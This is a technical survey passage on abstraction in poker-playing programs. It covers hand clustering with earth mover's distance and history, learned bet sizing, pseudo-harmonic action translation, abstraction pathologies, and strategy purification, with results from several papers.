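Gilpin and colleagues used L2 distance to compare their histograms, and it has the same fault here as on strength histograms. Under L2, a hand that moves into a strong bucket is as far from one that moves into a slightly stronger bucket as from one that moves into the weakest. *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to L2, and also points out that EMD is difficult to use instead, because the next round's buckets don't lie along a line and someone has to decide how far apart they are.

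One way to set these ground distances is to work backwards again. The distance between two river buckets is the difference in their average strength. The distance between two turn buckets is then the EMD between their average histograms over the river buckets, and so on back to the first round. In the example, hands in the strong turn bucket always finish at 0.9, while undecided hands finish at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Turning one histogram into the other means moving half the probability by 0.8, so the buckets are 0.4 apart. The weak bucket is also 0.4 from the undecided one. To turn hand X's histogram into hand Y's, all of its probability must move 0.4, so the two hands are 0.4 apart and no longer count as identical.

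Ganzfried and Sandholm (2014), in *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games*, published the first algorithm to combine EMD, histograms that take every later round into account, and imperfect recall. It did better in no-limit hold'em than the previous leading method, which used EMD and imperfect recall but compared hands only by their final strengths. According to Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, the 2014 algorithm is still the state of the art, and the programs Libratus and Pluribus both used it.

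Exact EMD is slow to compute when the buckets do not lie on a line, because there is no single-pass formula and each distance requires solving the linear program above. Even after merging deals that differ only in suit labels, there are 1,286,792 flop hands, so one iteration of *k*-means with 9,000 centers would need up to 11.6 billion distances. A center that averages many hands can also spread its probability over thousands of next-round buckets, which makes each linear program large.

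Programs therefore approximate the distance. When Fu and colleagues ran the 2014 algorithm for *KrwEmd*, the approximate distance from one histogram to another sometimes differed from the distance back, and the clustering had trouble converging. They stopped it after 1,000 rounds, which took an average of 1,428 seconds on one processor core in a small test game. Clustering by expected strength in the same game converged after about 12 rounds and 11 seconds.

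### History that the histograms leave out

All these features describe a hand's present and future but not its past. Fu and colleagues measured how many distinctions between hands this loses by comparing their grouping based on current and future outcomes with a finer one that adds history. Without history, two river hands count as the same if they win, tie and lose equally often against a random opponent hand, and two earlier hands count as the same if they have the same chances of moving into each group of the next round. They proved that no setting of the 2014 algorithm can separate hands that this grouping merges. The finer grouping also considers which groups a hand belonged to on earlier rounds, so it separates far more hands.

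| Round | Distinct hands after merging suits | Groups without history | Groups with history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preflop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

On the river, the grouping without history distinguishes only 20,687 kinds of hand, fewer than on the flop or the turn, because there is so little left to compare. The feature consists of how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands the player beats, ties and loses to. Before the flop, the feature summarizes about 42 billion combinations of opponent hands and public cards, and two different hands rarely match on all of it.

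A program limited to 9,000 river buckets can't use all 20,687, so the size of this loss doesn't matter there. Its buckets do need to capture the right distinctions. *KrwEmd* addresses this with a clustering algorithm of the same name. The algorithm describes a hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning, for the current round and for each earlier round. To compare two hands, it computes the EMD between their histograms on each round and adds the results with chosen weights. The ground distance is 1 from a loss to a tie and 2 from a loss to a win. With only three bars on a line, the EMD is the difference in losing rates plus the difference in winning rates, so the algorithm avoids the approximation problem.

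Fu and colleagues tested both ideas in Numeral211 hold'em, a game they designed for the purpose. It has a 40-card deck, two private cards per player, two public cards dealt one at a time, and three betting rounds with fixed bets. The last round has 62,020 distinct hands after merging suits, while the river in Texas hold'em has about 39,000 times as many. Grouping the Numeral211 hands without history gives 3,957 kinds, and grouping them with history gives 51,228.

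In plots of exploitability during training, the grouping with history came close to a solution with no loss of information, and the one without history did much worse. That comparison was unfair, because the grouping with history had 13 times as many buckets on the last round. With *KrwEmd*, the team gave both groupings the same number of buckets. At 3,957 last-round buckets, *KrwEmd* was less exploitable than the grouping without history for all the weights tested. In a coarser test with 100, 225 and 396 buckets on the three rounds, every version of it also beat both the 2014 algorithm and clustering by expected strength. The best versions gave the current round the most weight. In the coarser test, the best weights were 16 for the current round, 4 for the one before and 1 for the first.

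This is good evidence for using some of the buckets to distinguish hands by recent history, at least in a small limit game. Fu and colleagues expect the result to carry over to full Texas hold'em if only the settings are changed, but they haven't shown this. The clustering alone would be much harder, because their feature separates 577 million hands on the river in hold'em, compared with 51,070 on the last round of the test game. The test also doesn't include the opponent-cluster feature, which distinguishes some river hands of equal overall strength without using any history.

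### Abstraction without poker knowledge

Hand strength exists only in games where players compare hands at the end. Two methods from 2026 try to group situations without it.

Kim and Sandholm adapt word embedding, a technique from language processing. Word-embedding programs read a large body of text and assign each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Kim and Sandholm treat every action in a game, including the dealing of a card, as a word and records of play as the text, then cluster the lists with *k*-means. In a version of Kuhn poker with 256 cards instead of three, the nearest neighbors of card 127 were all between 119 and 126, even though the program had no information about the order of the cards. Kim and Sandholm also tried ready-made embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which need no training on the game but need a written description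 of each action. These models grouped poker hands of similar strength, but they also encoded suits in situations where suits make no difference.

The abstractions worked, but Kim and Sandholm found that they didn't outperform algorithms built for particular games. The Kuhn poker test is also tiny, with 1,024 information sets if each card has four decisions, as in the three-card game. The training text came from a billion hands played with an equilibrium strategy, which the researchers had to compute first. In a game that needs abstraction, no such strategy is available, so the hands would have to come from people or weaker programs.

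Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, get their features from CFR. Their method, WEVA, first runs a few iterations of CFR on the game without abstraction. It records how much each hand earns on average at every decision point, gives early decisions more weight, and clusters hands with similar earnings. It then solves the abstracted game as usual. This works because CFR ranks hands accurately long before it produces a good strategy. After ten iterations, the ranking of hands by value had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000, while the strategy was still far from equilibrium.

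They tested WEVA on river situations in no-limit hold'em, on a variant that splits the pot between two boards, and on an artificial game with random payoffs. A player can hold 1,081 different hands in the ordinary river game. The baselines were equity (the chance of winning against a random hand) and rank (a hand's place in the order of strength). For the two-board game, they added a baseline that uses a hand's rank on each board separately. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of the pot, averaged over ten random deals of the public cards.

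| Method | River, 50 buckets | River, 200 buckets | Two boards, 50 buckets | Two boards, 200 buckets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equity | 0.334 | 0.189 | 0.564 | 0.181 |
| Rank | 0.337 | 0.202 | 5.561 | 1.698 |
| Rank on each board | – | – | 0.272 | 0.058 |
| WEVA, 10 warm-up iterations | 0.279 | 0.202 | 0.190 | 0.036 |
| WEVA, 500 warm-up iterations | 0.244 | 0.143 | 0.169 | 0.025 |

The improvement is largest in the two-board game, where one ordering of hands can't describe strength on both boards. In ordinary hold'em, equity is hard to beat, and WEVA did slightly worse with 200 buckets and ten warm-up iterations. WEVA's advantage in hold'em comes from hands whose value depends on the cards they keep from the opponent. On a board of 7♥ 9♥ Q♥ 3♦ K♣, a player holding A♥ 2♠ has little chance of winning a showdown, but the hand is good for bluffing because the opponent can't have the best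 flush. Bucketing by equity groups it with other weak hands. Johanson and colleagues' opponent clusters also use more than a single strength number, and would have been a harder baseline for the river than equity or rank.

Li and Huang put the computation for the warm-up at about 2.7% of that needed to solve the abstract game, assuming ten warm-up iterations, 200 buckets and 2,000 solving iterations. By the same formula, the 500 warm-up iterations behind the best results take 135% as much computation as the solving. WEVA also has to hold the unabstracted game in memory during the warm-up. That is easy for one river situation with 1,081 hands per player, but it rules out using the method on the whole of no-limit hold'em.

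## Limiting bet sizes and interpreting other bets

Grouping hands does little to reduce the number of possible bets, which is the main source of no-limit hold'em's size. Programs therefore also use action abstraction, which keeps a few bet sizes in the abstract game and drops the rest. Many sizes are safe to drop. As Johanson points out, a program with a $20,000 stack gains little by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. But the remaining sizes are usually much further apart than that, and opponents can bet amounts between them, so the program also needs a rule for interpreting bets that its abstraction doesn't contain.

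### Why programs kept so few sizes

Each added bet size multiplies the size of the tree because players can use it again at every later decision. Suppose each of the four rounds allows at most three bets and nobody runs out of chips. With one bet size, a round can end in seven ways with both players still in the hand. Both players can check, or either player can open the betting and a call can follow the first, second or third bet. Three rounds give 343 routes to the river, and each route leads to eight possible decision points there.

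| Bet sizes | Ways to finish a round without a fold | Decision points on the river |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | 2,744 |
| 2 | 29 | 731,670 |
| 3 | 79 | 39,443,120 |

The program has to store a strategy at each of these points for every bucket of hands. Real trees grow more slowly because large bets soon use up the chips, but they still grow so fast that early programs kept only two or three bet sizes.

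Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2008), in *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player*, explain how they selected sizes for Tartanian, their entry in the 2007 competition. Players had 1,000 chips and blinds of 1 and 2, which gave the small blind 999 possible first actions. The team kept three bets that human players use often:

- Half the pot. The opponent needs a 25% chance of winning to call, so strong hands get paid, and a bluff only has to work one time in three.
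- The whole pot. This makes calling too expensive for most hands that still need to improve.
- All-in. This is often a poor play, but including it gives the program a stored response to very large bets.

They left out small bets, because an opponent can call them with almost anything. They also removed any bet that would commit more than half of a player's stack, since that player would nearly always put in the rest later. A bug kept the half-pot bet out of the competition version, which still finished second of ten. Nine years later, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), the most successful competition programs still used a handful of bets, usually set as fractions of the pot.

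### Computing the sizes

Half-street Kuhn poker, a version of the three-card game in which the first player can check or bet and the second can only call or fold, shows how much a bad size can cost. If the pot is 1 and the bet is $s$, the game is worth

$$V(s)=\frac{s(1-s)}{6(1+s)}$$

to the first player. A pot-size bet is worth nothing, because the second player can fold every queen, so the first player's king never gets paid. The best size is $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.414 of the pot.

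*Automated Action Abstraction of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Hawkin, Holte and Szafron, 2011) presents a method that finds such sizes while solving the game. When a player decides to bet, an extra "bet-sizing player" chooses between a low size $L$ and a high size $H$. This player receives the same payoff as the bettor but can't see any private cards, and nobody else sees the choice. If the sizing player chooses $H$ with probability $p$, the effective bet is $(1-p)L+pH$. For example, if $L$ is 0.8 times the pot, $H$ is 1.5 times the pot and $p$ is 0.4, the effective bet is 1.08 times the pot. Hawkin and colleagues showed that the two main players' strategies earn exactly what they would in a game with that single size. The algorithm can therefore search a whole range of sizes with the computation needed for one.

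Ordinary CFR didn't converge with the extra players, so the team used a smoother update that moves each effective size a little at a time. This method found the 0.414 bet in half-street Kuhn poker. The team then tried Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards, one private card per player, one public card and two betting rounds. With stacks of 400 antes, solving the game without action abstraction would have taken at least 1,480 gigabytes of memory. The abstraction had 1,800 states, and the sizing players added only 24.

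With pot-size and all-in bets, the first player lost 0.072 antes per hand. Replacing that player's pot-size bets with computed sizes reduced the loss to 0.060, and doing the same for the second player instead raised it to 0.078. These are useful gains, but a person still had to choose the range of sizes, 0.8 to 1.5. Six of the 18 sizes that mattered ended up between 1.4 and 1.5, so the upper limit may have been too low. Hawkin's doctoral thesis reports that a program using one of these algorithms won a division of the 2012 competition.

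Brown and Sandholm's regret transfer, from 2014, also adjusts bet sizes during solving. When a size changes, the regrets that CFR has accumulated are no longer correct. Regret transfer stores them as functions of the bet size, so it can update them without repeating any iterations. For example, if an action's total regret is $40s-30$, where $s$ is the bet size as a fraction of the pot, the regret is 10 for a pot-size bet and becomes −10 if the algorithm switches to half the pot. The method provably converges to the best sizes if the game's value meets a convexity condition.

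Both methods adjust a fixed number of bets. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) showed how to add new bets during the run. The algorithm starts with very few sizes and keeps estimating how much each player regrets not having the other sizes. If a missing bet would be an improvement, its regret grows in proportion to the number of iterations, while regret for the included actions grows only with the square root of that number. Each added bet slows every later iteration, so the algorithm waits to add one until the expected reduction in regret outweighs the slowdown.

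When the algorithm adds a new bet, it treats the bet as one that had always been available but that the player never chose. The earlier iterations therefore don't determine how the opponent would have responded, so the algorithm can choose those responses. It computes sensible ones by running CFR on a small auxiliary game that covers only the new branch, because random responses would make the bet look far too profitable. If the bet still has too much regret after this step, the algorithm gives less weight to all earlier iterations.

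Brown and Sandholm tested this on a version of Leduc hold'em with bets of any size from 1% to 100% of the pot. They compared it with fixed sets of two, three and five bet sizes. The best version was less exploitable than all three at every point in the run, and it kept improving after the fixed sets had leveled off. It is also guaranteed to converge eventually to an equilibrium of the full game, which no fixed set can guarantee. However, the test game has only six cards. In hold'em, the algorithm would run out of memory long before it had added every useful bet.

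Theory is of limited use for choosing bet sizes in poker. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, proved the first general bounds on what a player can lose by replacing a continuous range of actions with a few points. Even spacing minimizes the bound when the error grows linearly with the distance to the nearest point. But the proof requires play to have the same structure after every action in the range, which isn't true in no-limit poker because a larger bet leaves fewer chips for later raises.

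### Choosing sizes for each situation

A program that searches during play can use different bet sizes in each public state. In *RL-CFR*, Li, Fang and Huang (2024) trained a neural network to choose these sizes. They started from their own copy of ReBeL, an earlier program that solves the next part of the hand with CFR and uses a network to estimate the value of later positions. ReBeL always considers bets of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the pot, along with folding, calling and going all-in. At the current decision, RL-CFR replaces these three bets with up to three sizes of its own, each between zero and five times the pot.

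During training, the program solves each situation twice, once with the network's sizes and once with the default ones. The network's reward is the difference in expected winnings for the player to act. Its input is the public state, not the players' ranges, because ranges further down the tree change at every CFR iteration. Sizes that depended on them would change too, and CFR might not converge.

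RL-CFR beat the ReBeL copy by 64 mbb/h (margin of error 11) over 600,000 hands. It beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, by 84 (margin 17), while the copy beat Slumbot by only 18 (margin 16). The copy had less training than the original ReBeL, which beat Slumbot by 45. But RL-CFR used the same value network as the copy, so the improvement from 18 to 84 came from the bet sizes. RL-CFR also won by 23 mbb/h against a version with six fixed bet sizes at the current decision, using about two thirds of the computing time.

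Some of RL-CFR's choices contradict the early rules of thumb. In one sample hand, the turn card favored RL-CFR's range and the pot held 8 big blinds. The network included only one bet besides all-in, the minimum of 1 big blind, and the program's strategy was to make it 79% of the time. Li and colleagues reported a gain of 42 mbb/h over the default sizes. Tartanian's designers had excluded small bets like this because they considered them usually a bad idea.

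### Translating the opponent's bets

Better sizes improve a program's own bets, but the opponent can still bet any amount. The simplest form of action translation treats the opponent's bet as if it were the nearest size in the abstraction. In Tartanian's game, the small blind's largest first bet short of all-in was 5 chips, and all-in was 999. A bet of 500 is slightly closer to 5, so the program would call it with hands good enough to call only a 5-chip bet.

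Something like this happened in the 2007 competition. PokeMinn, which finished ninth of ten, often bet 144 chips before the flop, and Tartanian treated this as a pot-size bet. Tartanian lost about 42 chips a hand to PokeMinn, but would have lost only 1.5 a hand by folding every time. Gilpin and colleagues proposed comparing ratios instead of differences. The bet of 500 then counts as all-in, because 999 is only about twice 500, while 500 is 100 times 5.

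That rule still has a sharp boundary, so a bet of 70 chips counts as 5 and a bet of 71 counts as 999. In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron call such rules hard translation and describe an easy way to exploit them. If a program treats bets of 0.5 and 1.5 times the pot as the same bet, an opponent can make the larger one with good hands and the smaller one with bad hands. The opponent needs to know only the program's translation rule, which Schnizlein and colleagues could work out within 100 hands. They proposed soft translation, which picks randomly between nearby sizes, favoring closer ones.

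The remaining problem is which probabilities to use. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sizes in the abstraction just below and above the actual bet $x$, all as multiples of the pot, and let $f(x)$ be the probability of treating $x$ as $A$. In 2013, Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed five axioms:

1. A bet that is in the abstraction maps to itself, so $f(A)=1$ and $f(B)=0$.
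2. As $x$ moves from $A$ toward $B$, $f(x)$ falls.
3. Multiplying the pot and all the bets by the same number changes nothing.
4. $f$ changes smoothly with $x$, without jumps that an opponent could exploit.
5. $f$ changes smoothly with $A$ and $B$.

No mapping that researchers had seriously proposed before satisfied all five. Ganzfried and Sandholm's own, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, does:

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

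The formula comes from a simple game in which the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If the other player calls a bet of $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$, bluffing exactly breaks even. A program that knows only how to answer $A$ and $B$ can still call $x$ at this rate if it mixes the two answers so that

$$\frac{f(x)}{1+A}+\frac{1-f(x)}{1+B}=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

Solving for $f(x)$ gives the formula above. The obvious alternative is linear mapping, $f(x)=(B-x)/(B-A)$, which also satisfies the axioms.

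| $A$ | $B$ | $x$ | $f(x)$, linear | $f(x)$, pseudo-harmonic | Calls, linear | Calls, pseudo-harmonic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 40% | 33% |
| 1 | 199 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 25% | 1% |

In the second row, the program's abstraction contains a pot-size bet and an all-in bet of 199 times the pot, and the opponent bets halfway between them. Linear mapping treats this bet as pot-size half the time, so the program calls a quarter of the time. An opponent who makes the bet only with unbeatable hands wins an average of 25 pots per bet from these calls, compared with one pot under pseudo-harmonic mapping. Pseudo-harmonic mapping is more likely to treat any bet above about three times the pot as all-in than as pot-size.

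According to Sandholm, the pseudo-harmonic mapping was less exploitable than earlier mappings in three small games, and it did well against programs from the 2012 competition. Most of the leading teams adopted it.

### When the program has the wrong pot

Translation gives the program a response to the current bet, but the program then plays the rest of the hand from a stored situation whose pot and opposing range differ from the real ones. The following made-up hand shows how an opponent can exploit this, even against the pseudo-harmonic mapping.

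The pot is 2,000 chips on the turn, and both players have 19,000 left. The program's abstraction contains a pot-size bet and all-in, which is 9.5 times the pot. The opponent has a worthless hand and bets 6,000, three times the pot. The formula gives $f(3)=13/34$, so the program treats the bet as 2,000 with 38% probability and as all-in otherwise. If it follows the calling rule from the simple game, it calls half the time in the first case and about 10% of the time in the second. Overall it calls 25% of the time, which is exactly right for a bet of this size, so the bluff breaks even so far.

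But when the program does call, the opponent can infer a 76% chance that it treated the bet as 2,000, and goes all-in on the river. If so, the program is playing as if the pot were 6,000 and each player had 17,000 left, when the pot is really 14,000 and each has 13,000.

| | Actual hand | Program's stored situation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pot before the river bet | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| All-in bet | 13,000 | 17,000 |
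| Chance of winning needed to call | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| How often the simple rule calls | 52% | 26% |

The program calls only about half as often as it should, so the second bluff earns nearly 7,000 chips on average. In the other 24% of cases, the program has already treated its whole stack as committed. If we assume it then calls any further bet, the bluff loses 13,000 chips. The average profit over both cases is about 2,260 chips, or 23 big blinds, every time the program calls on the turn.

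The program's estimate of the opponent's range is also wrong. At equilibrium in the simple game, a third of pot-size bets are bluffs, compared with three sevenths of bets of three times the pot. The stored strategy therefore responds to the range for the wrong bet. And since the abstract game doesn't contain the 6,000-chip bet, its equilibrium doesn't protect against an opponent who makes that bet with some other selection of hands.

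This happened to Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that played four top professionals in 2015. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes two such hands. In the first, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had interpreted a raise as a smaller one, so it was using a strategy for a pot in which it had put only about 7,000. A call needed to win about 25% of the time to break even, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. In the second, the opponent made a flop raise slightly below the smallest one in the abstraction. Claudico's mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded top pair and a flush draw to an all-in bet, with about three quarters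 of its stack already in the pot.

A different mapping would change how often such errors happen and in which direction, but it would still be limited to the pots in the abstraction. Adding bet sizes would narrow the gaps between those pots but make the tree much larger. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls soft translation "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound" and cites tests from 2017 in which even the best abstraction-based programs were hugely exploitable. Some programs from the University of Alberta made bets they wouldn't otherwise have made, to bring the real pot back in line with the stored one. RL-CFR avoided translation in its match against Slumbot by adding the actual bet to the tree and solving again.

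## Why a finer abstraction can give a weaker strategy

For years, poker researchers used each increase in computer memory to solve a larger abstraction. They assumed that a finer abstraction, which resembles the real game more closely, would produce a stronger strategy. Several papers had stated this assumption, but according to *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (Waugh, 2009), nobody had questioned it. Competition results seemed to support it because, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstract game won every year.

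One abstraction refines another if it lets players tell apart at least the same situations and choose from at least the same actions. The assumption, stated precisely, is that an equilibrium of the refined game is never more exploitable in the real game than an equilibrium of the coarser one. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) gave it this form, called it monotonicity, and showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that it is false.

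A refinement gives a player more strategies to choose from. But CFR and similar algorithms look for two strategies that are in equilibrium with each other in the abstract game, where the opponent's strategy is limited too, rather than for the player's strategy that does best in the real game.

### A two-row example

Waugh and colleagues show the problem in a game where both players choose at the same time. Each number is the amount the column player pays the row player.

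| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability $p$, their expected payoffs against the four columns are $7$, $2+8p$, $8-3p$ and $6p$. The column player will pick the column with the lowest payoff, so the row player chooses $p$ to maximize the smallest of the four. This happens where c and d give equal payoffs. Solving $8-3p=6p$ gives $p=8/9$, which guarantees the row player an expected payoff of 5.33.

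If an abstraction leaves the column player only a and b, the row player can guarantee 7 by choosing B at least 5/8 of the time. Every $p$ from 5/8 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium strategy, including the true solution, 8/9. Adding column c refines the abstraction but leaves only one equilibrium, $p=6/11$, where b and c give the same payoff.

| Columns in the game | Equilibrium $p$ | Value in that game | Guaranteed in the full game |
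|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The refined game's value is closer to the true value, but its strategy is worse than every equilibrium strategy of the coarser game. Column c does well against B, so adding it shifts the row player toward A. The refined game still omits column d, which does best against A.

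Giving the row player more actions can also produce a weaker strategy. If the row player has only B and the column player has only c, the row player must play B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the row player also gets A, the equilibrium switches to A, because A earns 8 against c. But in the full game, the column player can answer A with d, which the abstraction left out, and the row player then earns 0.

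### Cards and bets in Leduc hold'em

The same thing happens in Leduc hold'em, the test game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, which is small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Waugh and colleagues solved many abstractions of it and measured the exploitability of the first player's strategy in thousandths of a small bet per hand (mb/h). For scale, a player who always folds loses 500 mb/h in the limit game.

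In the first round, the abstractions limit what a player knows about the private card. After the public card appears, the player learns only whether it pairs the private card.

| What the player knows about the private card | Opponent has the same abstraction | Opponent has no abstraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Jack or not | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| King or not | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Exact card | 359.9 | 55.2 |

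In the middle column, letting both players distinguish jacks from queens raises exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9 mb/h. Removing the rest of the first player's abstraction, while the opponent keeps the abstraction in the last row, raises it further, to 491.0. The first player can then represent a perfect strategy, but solving against such a limited opponent does not favor that strategy.

An abstract game can have many equilibria, so the solver may have picked a bad one. To test this, Waugh and colleagues wrote a linear program that finds the least exploitable equilibrium of an abstract game. For the abstraction in the last row, this lowered exploitability only to 357.7, still far above 272.2. The choice of equilibrium mattered more in some other games. When the first player had no abstraction and the opponent could only tell jacks from other cards, the solver's strategy was exploitable for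 345.7 and the least exploitable equilibrium for 232.9.

Adding bet sizes to the abstraction also didn't always reduce exploitability in a no-limit version with stacks of 12 chips and 12 possible bet sizes. When the abstraction allowed only all-in bets, exploitability was 238.0 thousandths of a chip per hand. Adding a pot-size bet for both players raised it to 373.3. With four sizes (half the pot, the pot, twice the pot and all-in), it fell to 94.0.

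When the strategy was computed against an opponent who could use every bet size, the player limited to all-in bets was exploitable for only 5.7. A good strategy with this single bet therefore existed, and almost all of the 238.0 came from computing the strategy against an opponent who could bet only all-in.

### When refinement is safe

The right-hand column of the card table improves at every step. Waugh and colleagues proved that this always happens when the opponent is unabstracted and the player has perfect recall. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy maximizes the player's worst-case payoff. If the opponent has every real strategy available, the worst case in the abstract game is also the worst case in the real one. Refining the player's abstraction then only enlarges the set over which the maximum is taken:

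$$\max_{\sigma_1\in\text{finer}}\;\min_{\sigma_2}\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\;\ge\;\max_{\sigma_1\in\text{coarser}}\;\min_{\sigma_2}\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

In the two-row game, a row player who has only B gets at least 5 against all four columns. Adding A raises this guarantee to 5.33, and adding a row can never lower it.

In 2009 this was little help for large games. An ordinary solver has to store strategies for both players, so abstracting the game for only one player would save at most about half the memory.

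### Overfitting in limit hold'em

These results came from Leduc hold'em, which is so small that they did not show how badly the programs entered in competitions were affected. Measuring that required computing a best response in full limit hold'em. The usual calculation visits every state once, and limit hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states, so it would take ten years at three billion states per second.

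In 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, reduced this to just over a day on 72 processors. Their program walks through public states instead of individual deals. The opponent's probability of reaching a public state with each hand doesn't depend on which hand the best-responding player holds, so the program can look these probabilities up once and use them for up to 1,326 hands. It also sorts hands by strength to compare them quickly at the showdown, and merges deals that differ only by suit labels. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts, which the processors share.

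The seven programs tested from the 2010 competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb/h. Even the least exploitable, Hyperborean, could lose more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition, was exploitable for 300 mbb/h, yet it beat Hyperborean by 3 mbb/h (margin of error 2). Close matches evidently gave little indication of how far each program was from equilibrium.

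Johanson and colleagues also measured the exploitability of strategies at intervals during long runs of CFR, in two abstractions of equal size. Exploitability in the abstract game falls as the run continues, but in the real game it fell quickly at first, then rose slowly for the rest of the run. They call this a form of overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Here the abstract game is the training data. The later iterations fine-tune the strategy against an opponent who is confined to the same buckets, and some of that tuning weakens it against an opponent who isn't.

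Solving a slightly wrong game could even make the strategy less exploitable. When the team gave the winner of each pot a 4% bonus during solving, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 261.2 mbb/h in the real game, compared with 267.2 without the bonus. They call the result surprising and suggest that the bonus may hide some of the errors that abstraction causes, but they don't claim to have explained it.

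### The least exploitable strategy in an abstraction

A poor result can mean that the abstraction contains no good strategy or that the solver chose the wrong strategy. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduced CFR-BR, which separates these two causes. One player uses the abstraction and learns by CFR, while the other plays a best response in the real game. The program recalculates this response as it goes instead of storing a full strategy, which makes the safe case above practical in limit hold'em. With perfect recall, CFR-BR approaches the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can express.

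In their 2013 comparison of hand groupings, Johanson and colleagues also solved the same abstractions with ordinary CFR. The table sets the real-game exploitability of those strategies beside the CFR-BR results, in mbb/h:

| Hand grouping | Recall | CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Percentiles | Perfect | 288.9 | 89.6 |
| Percentiles | Imperfect | 358.2 | 94.8 |
| EMD and opponent clusters | Perfect | 282.9 | 84.0 |
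| EMD and opponent clusters | Imperfect | 282.4 | 64.8 |

At least two thirds of the exploitability in the CFR column came from the choice of strategy, because the same buckets allowed a much less exploitable one. The CFR figures are also a poor guide to the quality of the abstractions. In the last two rows, they are almost the same for perfect and imperfect recall, although the imperfect-recall program was much stronger in matches and its abstraction allowed a safer strategy.

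However, CFR-BR strategies tend to lose slightly to ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstraction, because they protect against a worst-case opponent who isn't in the match. The algorithm also has to traverse the real game's tree repeatedly, which is possible in limit hold'em but not in the no-limit games used in competition. For those games, researchers later used a method called local best response, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

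### Rounding the probabilities

An easier repair is to change the strategy after solving. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argue that small probabilities in an abstract equilibrium often come from a coarse abstraction or from stopping the solver before it converges. Thresholding removes actions whose probabilities fall below a cutoff and rescales the rest. With a cutoff of 0.15, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.22 and 0. Purification goes further by always playing the most likely action, breaking ties at random.

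Purification improved 19 of 24 abstract strategies against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc hold'em, even though poker players need to mix strategies to hide information. For the strategy computed in an abstract game where each player could see their own exact private card, it reduced the loss from 46.2 to 1.9 mb/h. In all five cases where purification hurt, at least one player's abstraction hid the private card completely in the first round.

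A purified version of the Tartanian4 program won the 2010 no-limit event for total winnings. In direct play it beat a version with a cutoff of 0.15 by 80 mbb/h (margin 23). The two programs were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that purification helped in matches. Its effect on exploitability was less consistent. Ganzfried and colleagues tested two limit programs, their own GS6 and Hyperborean:

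| Rounding | GS6 (mbb/h) | Hyperborean (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| Cutoff 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
| Cutoff 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| Cutoff 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| Purification | 349.9 | 437.2 |

The Hyperborean figure without rounding is 100 mbb/h higher than in the 2011 tests, so the program may have been a different version. Ganzfried and colleagues think that GS6 benefited because its abstraction was coarser and had more noise to remove. With too much rounding, opponents can infer a program's cards from its bets, which would explain why even GS6 did best with a moderate cutoff. They also proved that purification can help or hurt by any amount, depending on the game, so a team has to test it on each program.

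### What the theoretical bounds require

Ideally, a designer could measure how much the merged situations differ and calculate a bound on the resulting exploitability before solving anything. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012), by Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, proved a bound of this kind for CFR in some imperfect-recall abstractions.

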